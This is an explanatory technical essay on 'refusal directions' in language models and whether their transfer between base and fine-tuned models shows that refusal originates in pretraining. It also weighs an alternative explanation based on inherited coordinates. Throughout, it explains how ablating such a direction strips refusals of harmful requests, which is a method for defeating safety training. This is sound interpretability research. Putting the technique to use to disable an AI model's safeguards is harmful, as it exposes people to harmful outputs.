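# Why shared refusal directions between base and fine-tuned models may not show pretrained origin

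## Refusal directions and how they are tested across models

A refusal direction is a direction in a language model's internal activations along which harmful requests differ, on average, from harmless ones. Researchers can change how often the model declines requests by removing or adding activity along this direction. They usually compute it from a finished assistant, but it often also works in the base model, the earlier, less trained model from which the developer made that assistant. Some researchers conclude that the base model had already learned to refuse. Another possible explanation is that the direction works in both models because they are closely related.

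### Base models, fine-tuned models and the residual stream

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. The result, before any instruction or safety training, is called a base model. A base model continues text. It may follow a question with an answer or with several similar questions, because its training text contains both patterns. If developers collected that text after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, it may also contain conversations with earlier assistants, including refusals.

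Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. Preference optimisation often follows, in which the model learns from pairs of answers where one is labelled better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common method. Many developers add reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. A fine-tuned model is a base model that has been trained further in these ways to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Released assistants are also called chat models.

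Fine-tuning adjusts the base model's weights. A new pretraining run starts from random weights, so two runs on the same data produce different weights. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) includes both models that come from the same pretraining run and models that come from different runs. In one batch of experiments, the researchers took three base models that shared a data recipe and put each through SFT and DPO with four random seeds. This produced twelve fine-tuned models in three families, where a family is a base model and every model made from it.

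All these models are transformers, the network design behind current language models. A transformer holds one vector for each token of its input, and every layer reads that vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) builds its analysis around this running sum, called the residual stream. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) counts 2*l* + 1 terms in the sum at the input of layer *l*, counting layers from zero. These are the token's initial embedding and, from each earlier layer, one attention output and one feed-forward (MLP) output. Later layers receive information from earlier ones only through the residual stream. Each vector has *d* coordinates, where *d* is a few thousand in the models that most refusal studies use.

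In theory, no single coordinate of the residual stream should matter more than any mixture of coordinates. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) reports that real models depart from this, and tentatively attributes the departure to the Adam optimiser, a standard training algorithm that rescales each coordinate separately. Researchers still generally represent a concept inside a model as a direction, which is a fixed mixture of coordinates. The residual stream vector lies further along that direction when the concept is present in the text.

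### Computing and using the direction

To find a refusal direction, researchers run a model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones. They record the residual stream vector *h* at one layer and one token position, average it over each set, and subtract:

*r* = mean(*h* | harmful) − mean(*h* | harmless)

This method, called difference-in-means, gives a separate *r* for each layer and token position. The token position is normally after the end of the request, close to where the reply begins. Researchers keep one candidate that performs well on held-out requests, so the direction they report as a model's refusal direction depends partly on how they select it.

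Residual stream vectors tend to point in a similar direction whatever the text, but *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) explains that any constant offset cancels when one mean is subtracted from the other. Any systematic difference between the two sets stays in *r*. Harmful requests differ from harmless ones in topic as well as in whether the model declines them, and the subtraction does not separate these two differences.

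Two interventions make use of *r*. Write |*r*| for its length and *u* = *r*/|*r*| for the vector of length 1 that points the same way. Ablation removes the part of the activation that lies along *u*, and addition, which researchers also call steering, shifts the activation by a multiple *a* of the direction:

- ablation: *h* becomes *h* − (*h*·*u*)*u*
- addition: *h* becomes *h* + *a*·*r*

The dot product *h*·*u* (multiply matching coordinates, then sum) measures how far *h* extends along *u* and is called the projection of *h* on *u*.

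Take a toy model with only two coordinates. Suppose that its harmful requests average (4, 5) and its harmless ones (1, 1). Then *r* = (3, 4), its length is 5, and *u* = (0.6, 0.8). One particular harmful request gives *h* = (5, 5), whose projection is 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 7. Ablation turns it into (5, 5) − 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), which has a projection of zero. Now take a harmless request at (2, 1). Adding *r* once moves it to (5, 5), exactly where the harmful request lay, and from there on the later layers process the two identically. Ablating it instead moves it to (0.8, −0.6), so ablation also leaves the two requests in the same place. (In a real model thousands of other coordinates would still keep them apart.)

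In the toy example, an average harmless request has a projection of 1.4. Ablation sets the projection to zero for harmful and harmless requests alike, a value typical of neither. An offset shared by both kinds of request also affects ablation, because it cancels out of *r* but not out of *h*·*u*. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, follow the common practice of ablating at every layer but shifting the activation at only one.

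Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced this form of the method in their 2024 paper *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They tested 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each model, ablating a single direction sharply lowered the rate of refusal on harmful requests, and adding the same direction made the model refuse harmless ones. In an appendix, they also looked for the direction in base models.

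Later work has kept the method but revised the claim that there is only one refusal direction. Wollschläger and colleagues used gradient descent, rather than subtracting averages, to search for any direction with the right effects in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They found cones of such directions. Each cone contains every combination, with non-negative weights, of a few mutually perpendicular directions, and every combination influences refusal. All the models had cones of up to five dimensions, although more of the sampled directions worked poorly as the dimension grew. The researchers also found several directions that affect refusal without disturbing one another. Vectors from two models can therefore point in different directions and both be refusal directions.

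### Testing a direction in another model

A fine-tuned model has the same dimensions as its base model, so a vector from one can be used in the other without conversion. A researcher can extract a refusal direction from either model and apply it to either, which gives four combinations of source and target model.

| | Applied to the base model | Applied to the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| **Direction from the base model** | test within the base model | forward transfer |
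| **Direction from the fine-tuned model** | backward transfer | test within the fine-tuned model |

Arditi and colleagues' main experiments belong in the bottom right cell. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tried backward transfer by steering base models with a vector from the chat model.

The within-model tests are reference points because a direction that has no effect in the model it came from tells us nothing by failing in another. Even successful backward transfer doesn't show whether a direction extracted from the base model, using harmful and harmless requests, works in that model. Only the test in the top left cell shows that. In forward transfer, the vector predates all post-training but acts on layers that have been through refusal training, whereas in backward transfer the vector comes from the model trained to refuse and acts on layers that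 have had no post-training.

A chat model takes its input in a fixed template, with markers for the user's turn and its own, and a base model may never have been trained on that template. Researchers therefore have to choose a format for the base model and find a token position in it that corresponds to the one where they took *r*. If the prompt includes an instruction to be a helpful and polite assistant, that alone could make a base model imitate one, which would make the result harder to interpret. Ablation can lower refusal only where a model already refuses, so in a base model that seldom refuses, there is little room for ablation to lower the refusal rate and plenty for addition to raise it.

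### Similar directions, similar projections, similar effects

A claim that two models "share" a refusal direction can rest on any of three measurements. The first compares the two models' directions. The second projects one model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts onto the other model's direction and checks whether the two groups separate. The third applies one model's direction in the other as an intervention and measures the effect on its replies. Researchers often treat these measurements as interchangeable, but they can give different results.

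Researchers usually compare directions by cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It depends only on the angle between the vectors, and is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In the toy model, the cosine similarity of (3, 4) and (4, 3) is 24/25, or 0.96, and that of (3, 4) and (4, −3) is 0.

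Judging a cosine requires knowing what chance would produce, which depends on the number of coordinates, *d*. If two random vectors have length 1 and the axes are rotated so that one vector lies along the first axis, the cosine is the first coordinate of the other. That vector's squared coordinates sum to 1, so by symmetry each averages 1/*d*. The first coordinate is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the cosine has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√*d*. In two dimensions the standard deviation is 0.71, and chance could easily produce almost any cosine. At *d* = 4096 it is 1/64, or about 0.016. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* counts a cosine as above the baseline beyond two standard deviations, and *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) gives 0.05 as a value that random cosines hardly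 ever reach in models of about this width.

A cosine similarity can be well above chance and still be small. At *d* = 4096, a cosine of 0.1 is more than six standard deviations above chance, but the two vectors are 84 degrees apart. The calculation also assumes that all directions are equally likely, which nobody would expect of two vectors computed from similar prompts in closely related networks. An above-chance cosine shows that the two directions have something in common, but not that the common part concerns refusal.

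Projections can separate prompts even when the directions differ considerably. In the toy model, the horizontal direction (1, 0) has a cosine of 0.6 with *r*. If we use it in place of *u*, harmful requests average 4 and harmless ones 1, so the gap shrinks from 5 to 3, in proportion to the cosine. Even a direction with a cosine of 0.1 will separate prompts well if they scatter little along it. Studies often summarise this separation as an AUC, the probability that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

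A refusal direction that predicts a model's behaviour well may not control it. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) studied models that can call software tools and found that a low projection on the refusal direction predicted an unsafe tool call in every model, with an AUC between 0.76 and 0.86. Ablating the direction lowered refusal of harmful requests in Command-R and, more weakly, in Mistral and Llama, but raised it in Qwen and Gemma. Adding the direction at its natural size made Qwen and Llama refuse benign requests but had no effect in Mistral or Gemma. These results are not fully comparable, because the prediction concerned tool calls and the ablation concerned plain text requests. Even so, measuring only projections in Gemma would have given a wrong idea of what the direction does there.

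Refusal directions can also have similar effects even when the directions themselves differ. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed directions for eleven kinds of refusal, from hate speech to questions too incomplete to answer. Cosines between them were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost perpendicular. Steering along nearly any of them had much the same effect, making the model refuse more requests, both harmful and benign. Part of this agreement may be a ceiling effect, since at the reported strengths most of the directions made the models refuse almost everything. Ablation revealed differences that steering alone would have missed. In Qwen, ablating one direction changed under 1% of the refusals of harmful requests into non-refusals, and ablating another changed 73.5%.

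Two directions can have a cosine similarity of zero and still affect each other. When Wollschläger and colleagues ablated a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction, activations in later layers aligned less with the difference-in-means direction. Ablating the difference-in-means direction likewise reduced alignment with the perpendicular one. A change along one direction can affect another through the non-linear layers in between.

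Intervention results need their own baseline, because a large enough push in any direction will disturb a model. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) studies models that should decline questions an image cannot answer, and compares its refusal direction with random directions and with directions computed from shuffled labels. The real direction raised refusal by 4.9 to 11.9 percentage points more than these controls. The study cautions that such a result shows that the direction can control refusal under the tested intervention, but leaves open whether the unmodified model uses that direction. The same caution applies to transfer between models.

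A direction from a fine-tuned model often changes refusal in its base model too. The base model may have already learned to refuse using that direction. Alternatively, fine-tuning may leave the base model's internal coordinates largely in place, so that a direction keeps its meaning in both models regardless of when the behaviour was learned. Which experiments could distinguish these explanations?

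## What the transfer experiments between base and fine-tuned models found

Most of the evidence that a refusal direction originates in pretraining comes from two studies published in 2024. Arditi and colleagues projected base models' activations onto directions taken from chat models, and Kissane and colleagues used such directions to change what base models write. Both groups concluded that fine-tuning builds on something already present in the base model. Kissane and colleagues went further, arguing that transfer works because the base model had already learned to use this direction to refuse, a view called the pretrained-refusal reading. A 2023 experiment had already moved vectors the other way, from a base model into its chat model, but it led to a more modest conclusion.

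### Projecting base models onto the chat model's direction

Arditi and colleagues describe refusal as a behaviour that models develop only in fine-tuning. In Appendix J of their paper, they tested whether the refusal direction might exist before then. They took the direction from each chat model, ran that model and its base model on harmful and harmless requests, and projected both models' activations onto the direction. Harmful and harmless requests separated in the base models much as they did in the chat models. They concluded that the direction exists before fine-tuning and that fine-tuning repurposes it for refusal.

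The word "repurposes" does not specify what the direction did beforehand. Arditi and colleagues did not add or ablate the direction in any base model, so the appendix has evidence about base models' activations but not about their replies. They also gave the base models requests without a chat template, so nothing in the prompt marked the next words as those of an assistant who might decline. The activations for harmful and harmless requests still separated along the direction. The lack of a template makes imitation of an assistant an unlikely cause, but it also means that the separation could reflect harmful content in the request rather than an upcoming refusal.

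A plain request also lacks the template tokens that a chat model's direction normally comes from. The separation persisted despite this mismatch, which suggests that the signal is fairly robust. Still, separation is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than a successful intervention would be.

### Adding and ablating directions in base models

Kissane, Krzyzanowski, Conmy and Nanda tested base models' replies using three pairs of models: Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B with their official chat versions, and LLaMA 1 7B with Vicuna 7B v1.1, a chat model fine-tuned from it. They computed a refusal direction for each model from 32 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, and applied both models' directions to the base model. As is usual, they ablated the directions at every layer but added them at only one, and they tuned how strongly they added them.

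Each base model needed a prompt format. Qwen's base model worked well with the chat template, which surprised the researchers. Gemma's mostly repeated the instruction or produced nonsense, so the researchers changed the template slightly, adding colons and replacing the label "model" with "assistant". Vicuna's template normally begins by describing an assistant that gives "helpful, detailed, and polite answers". The researchers removed this description when they tested LLaMA 1, so that it could not prompt the model to imitate such an assistant.

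Even so, all three base models saw text that labelled the next speaker as an assistant. The refusal rates below therefore describe how a base model continues a conversation with an assistant, not how it continues text in general. A commenter on the post said that a base model would probably predict fewer scruples from a "henchman" than from an "assistant".

Before intervening, the researchers gave each model 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. They counted a reply as a refusal if it began with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry", and also read replies as a check. On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and the chat models 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests. With 100 requests per model, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so chance cannot explain the gap between 48% and 3%. The count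 may miss some refusals, since base models are less likely to use the stock phrases.

These baseline rates, which involve no refusal direction, are probably the study's most direct evidence that base models can refuse. The interventions address whether a base model refuses through the same direction as its chat model.

Adding either the base model's own refusal direction or the chat model's raised the base models' refusal of harmful requests to over 88%, close to the chat models' normal rate. The two directions usually produced replies with slightly different wording. Both also made base models refuse harmless requests from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. In Qwen and Gemma, ablating either direction almost eliminated refusal. Kissane and colleagues concluded that these two base models already use the same refusal representations and mechanisms as their chat models, and that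 fine-tuning reinforces them.

The two interventions support different parts of that conclusion. If adding the chat model's direction makes the base model refuse, then layers with no post-training can turn activity along that direction into the words of a refusal. This is little evidence about how the base model behaves without the intervention. Ablation is better evidence for the pretrained-refusal reading, because it shows that the refusals the base model produces by itself depend on activity along the direction.

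The scoring method makes the ablation result a little harder to interpret. A reply that doesn't open with a stock refusal phrase counts as a non-refusal, even if it is nonsense or repeats the request, and base models are prone to both. Ablation could therefore lower the refusal count just by damaging the text. The researchers partly guarded against this by reading the replies themselves, and their published examples include an ablated Gemma base model that no longer declines a harmful request.

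The word "mechanisms" is also stronger than the experiments support. Two models can depend on the same direction even if different attention heads and MLP layers write to it or read from it in each. Kissane and colleagues did not trace these components, and they list a better understanding of refusal circuits as a goal for future work.

### The exception of LLaMA 1

All the web text used to train LLaMA 1 7B was collected before November 2022, so the model cannot have learned to refuse from ChatGPT's replies. It still refused about half of the harmful requests, but its refusals were often short and blunt, whereas Vicuna's were long and moralising.

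In this pair too, adding either LLaMA 1's or Vicuna's direction made the base model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. However, LLaMA 1's own direction often produced what the researchers call incompetent refusals, in which the model claims not to understand the request or to be unable to help. Ablation did not significantly change how often LLaMA 1 refused. In Vicuna, ablating its own direction removed refusals, but ablating LLaMA 1's direction did not.

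Ablating LLaMA 1's refusal direction did not lower refusal even in LLaMA 1, so its failure to lower refusal in Vicuna is little evidence about transfer. Ablating Vicuna's direction lowered refusal in Vicuna but not in LLaMA 1, which is evidence that the base model's refusals do not depend on the direction that Vicuna's refusals depend on.

Yet adding Vicuna's refusal direction to LLaMA 1 made it refuse more. A base model can evidently respond to a chat model's refusal direction even when its own refusals come about in some other way. Since backward addition works in LLaMA 1, where the pretrained-refusal reading seems to be false, its success in Qwen and Gemma cannot by itself show that the reading is true of them. The case for those two models has to rest on ablation.

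Kissane and colleagues offer several possible explanations for the exception. Refusal in LLaMA 1 may not depend on a single direction, or incompetent refusals may have a separate direction that other prompts would reveal. LLaMA 1 is also a weaker model that sometimes just repeats the instruction, and developers changed their pretraining methods for later models. Another possible explanation is the lack of ChatGPT text in LLaMA 1's pretraining data. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate these explanations because they studied only one model from before ChatGPT.

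### Moving vectors from a base model to its chat model

Kissane and colleagues cite an earlier test of forward transfer. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) computed vectors for seven behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy, hallucination and a preference for immediate rewards.

Their method starts from multiple-choice questions with two answers, one showing the behaviour and the other its opposite. The researchers run the model on the same question twice, once with each answer letter at the end. They record the residual stream vector *h* at the letter and average the difference over all questions:

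*v* = mean[*h*(question, letter for the behaviour) − *h*(question, other letter)]

Both prompts in a pair contain the same question, so its topic cancels out and the refusal vector contrasts declining with complying. Directions based on harmful and harmless requests are more ambiguous because they may also reflect differences in topic. However, the refusal vector is measured as the model processes an answer letter, while the other studies measure the refusal direction as the model is about to reply to a harmful request, so the two may not match.

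Panickssery and colleagues computed these vectors in the Llama 2 7B base model and added them to Llama 2 7B Chat. The effect carried over substantially, especially between layers 10 and 15. The cosine similarity between the base and chat vectors fell in deeper layers, apart from a peak between layers 7 and 15. The researchers inferred that reinforcement learning from human feedback, part of Llama 2 Chat's post-training, changes the model's representations less in those layers than in others.

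The steering result alone would not justify that inference. The chat model's own vectors work best at layer 13 and adjacent layers, so a vector from any source might work best there. The cosine peak is better evidence of similarity because it does not depend on how easy a layer is to steer.

Results on multiple-choice questions also may not carry over to free text. In another experiment at layer 13, the researchers steered Llama 2 7B Chat with its own vectors and had GPT-4 rate its open-ended answers on a ten-point scale. Even the chat model's own refusal vector had almost no effect: the refusal rating was 4.60 when they subtracted the vector, 4.62 without steering and 4.62 when they added it. Adding the vector for corrigibility, or willingness to accept correction, at the same strength raised the corrigibility rating from 2.82 to 4.70. The fact that the base model's refusal vector transferred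 on multiple-choice questions therefore doesn't show that it could control written refusals.

Panickssery and colleagues took the transfer as a sign that the two models represent information similarly. They did not conclude that the base model had already learned refusal or the other six behaviours. The same kind of result can therefore support a claim about refusal in particular or about the relationship between two models, and in their data the refusal vector was just one of several that transferred.

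Later studies found less support for transfer from base models to fine-tuned ones. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) found that refusal directions transferred from fine-tuned models to base models but not the other way round, in tests that included Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B. If fine-tuning only strengthened a direction already in use, one would expect the base model's direction to work in the fine-tuned model too. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) fine-tuned base models from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen3 families with three training methods, and each method moved the refusal direction away from the base model's.

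### Which claim each combination supports

The table sets out the results for each combination of source and target model.

| Direction from | Applied to | Results | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Base model | Kissane and colleagues: addition raised refusal in all three models; ablation nearly ended it in Qwen and Gemma but not in LLaMA 1 | The base model can refuse by means of a direction in its own activations |
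| Fine-tuned model | Base model | Arditi and colleagues: projections separated harmful from harmless requests. Kissane and colleagues: addition worked in all three models, ablation in Qwen and Gemma | The base model responds to the fine-tuned model's direction; where ablation works, its own refusals also depend on it |
| Base model | Fine-tuned model | Panickssery and colleagues: vectors for seven behaviours carried over. Kissane and colleagues: ablation failed in Vicuna. Du and colleagues: refusal directions did not transfer effectively | A direction that predates post-training still has an effect afterwards |
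| Fine-tuned model | Fine-tuned model | Arditi and colleagues: addition and ablation worked in 13 chat models. Kissane and colleagues: ablation worked in Vicuna | The direction works where it came from, which says nothing about its origin |

The tests in the top row use only the base model and involve no transfer. If a base model refuses, and ablating a direction extracted from its own activations stops the refusals, then pretraining has produced refusals that depend on that direction. Backward transfer is needed only to show that the chat model uses the same direction.

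Kissane and colleagues found that, for Qwen and Gemma, ablating either the base model's or the chat model's direction nearly ends refusal in the base model. But a single model can have many refusal directions, so the chat model might still rely on a different one from its base model. Testing the base direction in the chat model would help show whether it does, but Kissane and colleagues describe such a test only for Vicuna.

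### Chat transcripts in the pretraining data

Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 appeared after ChatGPT, so their pretraining text may contain its refusals, as Kissane and colleagues acknowledged. Commenters on the post doubted that these were base models in the usual sense. They pointed out that Qwen2's developers had mixed instruction data into pretraining and described this as similar to what they had done for earlier Qwen models, and that Gemma 2's developers had filtered unsafe content out of their pretraining text. One commenter suggested a test on Pythia, a family of models with well-documented training data. A co-author replied that Pythia 12B refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt contained only plain labels for the user and the assistant. When the prompt began with Vicuna's description of a polite assistant, Pythia refused all the requests, though many of these were incompetent refusals.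 The co-author agreed that little is known about how developers pretrained Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5, and the post lists this among its limitations.

Pythia and LLaMA 1 show that a base model can produce refusals without having been trained on ChatGPT's. Kissane and colleagues also credit Qi and colleagues with finding refusals in the Llama 2 7B base model, whose training data ends in September 2022. A commenter suggested that people often write online that they are sorry but cannot help because they do not know how. This may explain some of the refusals, since a count based on opening phrases would include such replies. But inability alone would not explain why the three base models in the main experiment refused so few harmless requests, unless the harmful ones were much harder to answer.

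Pythia's jump from 13% to 100% also shows how much the prompt matters, which is why Kissane and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact refusal rates of base models. Refusal rates also differ between base models. When Nguyen and colleagues gave three of them harmless prompts that sound dangerous, refusal phrases appeared in 17.2% of replies from Qwen3-8B, 6.0% from Llama 3.1 8B and 0.4% from Gemma 2 9B.

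If Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 did learn from assistants' refusals, the pretrained-refusal reading could still be correct for them, but it would be less significant, since their refusal direction would have come from pretraining only because their developers had included the kind of text usually used in post-training. The clearest ablation results come from these two models, and ablation failed in the only model in the main experiment without this problem. Three models are too few to show that the training data caused the difference.

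### Missing comparisons

Kissane and colleagues compare each model's behavior with and without the intervention. They describe no tests with random directions, directions from unrelated models, or directions for concepts other than refusal, and some of these omissions are more serious than others.

Testing random directions as a control would probably not have changed the ablation findings. Ablating a random direction removes, on average, only 1/*d* of the squared length of a vector with *d* coordinates. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B, which has 1,024 coordinates, that is about 0.1%, which seems too little to end refusal. Ablating a direction along which the activations are large, such as their overall average, would be a more demanding comparison because it removes much more. For addition, the natural comparison is a random vector of the same length. If adding it disrupted the model, the text would more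 likely be garbled than begin with "I cannot", so this control would probably not change the main findings either.

In all these experiments, the source and target are either the same model or a base model and a chat model made from it. The researchers therefore cannot tell whether a direction works in the target because both models refuse in the same way or because one is a modified copy of the other. Testing directions from unrelated models would show how far transfer depends on common ancestry.

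The lack of tests on other concepts matters most for the claim about pretraining. If a direction for a behaviour that pretraining could not have taught also worked in the base model, then backward transfer would be possible without pretrained origin, and the transfer of a refusal direction would be much weaker evidence of it. Panickssery and colleagues did test several behaviours, but they moved vectors from the base model to the chat model, and a vector computed in a base model cannot represent something that only fine-tuning taught. None of the three studies measured how often directions in general transfer from a fine-tuned model to its base model, so there is no baseline for the success rate for refusal.

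## How an inherited coordinate system could produce the same results

A fine-tuned model starts as an exact copy of its base model, so before the first step of fine-tuning, every direction has the same effect in both, whether or not it relates to refusal. If fine-tuning then changes the network only a little, most directions will keep roughly the same effects, and a refusal direction may transfer for that reason alone. On the inherited-coordinates reading, transfer works because fine-tuning keeps the base model's internal coordinates, regardless of what each model learned or when.

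The pretrained-refusal reading is the more specific claim that transfer works because the base model had already learned to refuse using this direction. It also requires inherited coordinates, because if fine-tuning scrambled them, a vector from one model would be meaningless in the other even if both refused in the same way. The disagreement is about whether inherited coordinates alone are enough to produce the transfer results.

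### Four claims about the base model

"Refusal comes from pretraining" can mean at least four things, listed here from weakest to strongest. The pretrained-refusal reading accepts all of them.

| Claim about the base model | Evidence for it | Inherited-coordinates reading |
|---|---|---|
| It has the coordinate: its layers write to and read from the direction much as the fine-tuned model's layers do | Directions of many kinds keep their effects between the two models | Accepts it, as the explanation of transfer |
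| It represents harmfulness along the direction | Harmful and harmless requests separate along it, for reasons other than topic | Leaves it open |
| It turns activity along the direction into refusing text | Adding the direction makes it refuse | Accepts it, but as a by-product of having similar layers |
| It does so unprompted on harmful requests | It refuses without intervention, and ablating the direction stops the refusals | Leaves it open, since shared coordinates do not imply it |

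The first claim means that the vector has a similar function in the base model, not just that it exists there, since any list of *d* numbers is a vector in the model's activation space. The claims about harmfulness and refusing text are also independent. A model could represent a request as harmful and still answer it, or it could refuse when steered along a direction that its activations never vary along otherwise.

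Llama 3.1 8B falls far short of the strongest claim, though it satisfies the one before it. Du and colleagues found that the base model refused 21% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones without any intervention. Adding the base model's own refusal direction raised refusal of harmless requests to 59%. Ablating it lowered refusal of harmful requests only to 17%, a drop within sampling error for 100 prompts per test. So activity along the direction can make this base model refuse, but its refusals without intervention seem to arise mostly in some other way, as they did in LLaMA 1.

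### Why separate pretraining runs have different coordinates

The inherited-coordinates explanation relies on a symmetry of the transformer. If you rotate the whole residual stream and adjust the weights to match, the model's outputs stay exactly the same.

Each layer first normalises the residual stream vector *h*. In most current models this step is RMSNorm, which divides *h* by its overall size and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. The gains can be folded into the matrix that comes next, which leaves only the division. Write *A* for the matrix with which a layer reads from the stream, *B* for the matrix with which it writes to it, and *f* for everything in between, including attention. The layer then computes:

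*h* becomes *h* + *B f*(*A* norm(*h*))

After the last layer, an output matrix *V* turns norm(*h*) into a score for every word in the vocabulary. Now take an orthogonal matrix *Q*, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths or the angles between them. Its transpose undoes it, so *Q*ᵀ*Q* is the identity. Multiply everything that writes to the stream by *Q*, so that each token embedding *e* becomes *Qe* and each *B* becomes *QB*. Multiply everything that reads from the stream by *Q*ᵀ, so that each *A* becomes *AQ*ᵀ and *V* becomes *VQ*ᵀ. Then follow the computation through:

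1. The stream starts at *Qe* instead of *e*.
2. Rotation preserves length, so norm(*Qh*) = *Q* norm(*h*).
3. The layer reads *AQ*ᵀ*Q* norm(*h*) = *A* norm(*h*). These are the same numbers as before, so *f* gives the same result.
4. The layer writes *QB f*(*A* norm(*h*)), and the new stream is *Q* times the old one. Every later layer repeats these steps.
5. The output matrix gives *VQ*ᵀ*Q* norm(*h*) = *V* norm(*h*), the original scores.

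*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proved this result and used it to compress models. Some older models use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean of the coordinates and so treats one direction specially (*Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, 2026). *SliceGPT* handles these models by moving the subtraction into the neighbouring matrices. As *ARO* (2026) stresses, the same *Q* has to serve the embeddings, all the layers and the output matrix, so the coordinates belong to the network as a whole. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) proves that the rotation leaves the outputs identical, so nobody can detect it from the outputs alone.

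The activations do change, and so does every direction computed from them. Multiplying each mean activation by *Q* also multiplies the difference between two means by *Q*, so *r* becomes *Qr*. In the earlier toy model, the mean activation was (4, 5) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones, so *r* was (3, 4). A quarter turn moves the two means to (−5, 4) and (−1, 1), so the new refusal direction is (−4, 3), which has a cosine similarity of 0 with the old one. Adding the old direction to a request's activation in the rotated model doesn't change that activation's projection on the new direction. Yet the two models give the same reply to every prompt, including the ones they refuse.

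Pretraining starts from random weights, usually drawn in a way that favours no rotation over any other, so each run's coordinates are largely due to chance. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) compared nine runs of Pythia 70M, a small model with 512 coordinates, and computed the rotation that best matched one run's activations to another's. A random rotation should lie at a distance of about √(2 × 512) = 32 from no rotation, and the fitted rotations averaged 31.99. This fits the finding in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* that refusal directions from separate runs are nearly perpendicular.

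One could object that the axes in trained models are not arbitrary. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah found that some axes were favoured and suspected that the Adam optimiser was the cause. *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* supports this suspicion, since a small model trained with plain stochastic gradient descent had no favoured axes. If every run favoured the same axes for the same concepts, representations from separate runs would line up.

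*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) shows that rotating the coordinates generally affects training with Adam, but reordering the axes or flipping their signs does not. A run is therefore as likely to put a concept on axis 17 as on axis 302 with the opposite sign. This symmetry is enough to remove any expected alignment between separate runs. Suppose *u* and *w* are unit vectors in *d* dimensions, and the coordinates of *w* are randomly reordered and their signs randomly flipped. The random signs make the average cosine between *u* and *w* 0. Reordering makes each squared coordinate of *w* average 1/*d*, so the squared cosine also averages 1/*d*. The standard deviation of the cosine is therefore 1/√*d*, the same as for a fully random rotation. McCann's fitted rotations were also no closer to a simple reordering of the axes than random rotations would be.

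Two models from separate training runs can therefore refuse by the same computation even though a direction from one does nothing in the other. A vector can transfer without conversion only if the models also share something else.

### How far post-training moves the weights

Fine-tuning could in principle rotate the coordinates, but the gradient doesn't push the weights that way, because a rotation leaves the loss unchanged. Adam's rescaling of the gradient could still cause some drift, so it is worth measuring how far the weights move.

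Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, compared eight base models with their official instruction-tuned versions. The main measure is relative change, which is the size of the difference between two matrices divided by the size of the original. A matrix's size here is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) uses a similar ratio to compare SFT with reinforcement learning, and *What Broke & Why* (2026) breaks down the changes from reinforcement learning by part of the network.

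| Study | Model | Training | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang | Mistral 7B v0.3 | full post-training | 0.006 |
| Wang | Qwen2.5 7B | full post-training | 0.015 |
| Wang | Llama 3.1 8B | full post-training | 0.045 |
| Wang | Llama 3.2 1B | full post-training | 0.156 |
| *Sparse but Critical* | Qwen2.5 32B | SFT / reinforcement learning | 0.0035 / 0.0014 |
| *Sparse but Critical* | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | SFT / reinforcement learning | 0.0094 / 0.0014 |
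| *What Broke & Why* | a 14B model | reinforcement learning | 0.0011 in attention and MLP layers |

For comparison, a random rotation would produce a relative change of about √2 (1.41), because the rotated matrix has the same norm as the original and almost no correlation with it. The largest value in the table, 0.156, is about a ninth of that. If a matrix uses all directions about equally and the whole change were a rotation, 0.156 would correspond to a typical angle of 9 degrees, and 0.006 to a third of a degree.

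The changes are small but widespread. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) found that about 98% of the parameters of Qwen3 14B changed in every post-trained version. Wang also shows that models that compute similar things need not have similar weights. Shuffling the internal neurons of one MLP layer in a Qwen2.5 model left the layer's function intact, but reduced the cosine similarity between its weights and those of the instruction-tuned version from about 1 to 0.002. Post-training had kept the base model's arrangement of neurons, even though a different arrangement could have produced the same behaviour.

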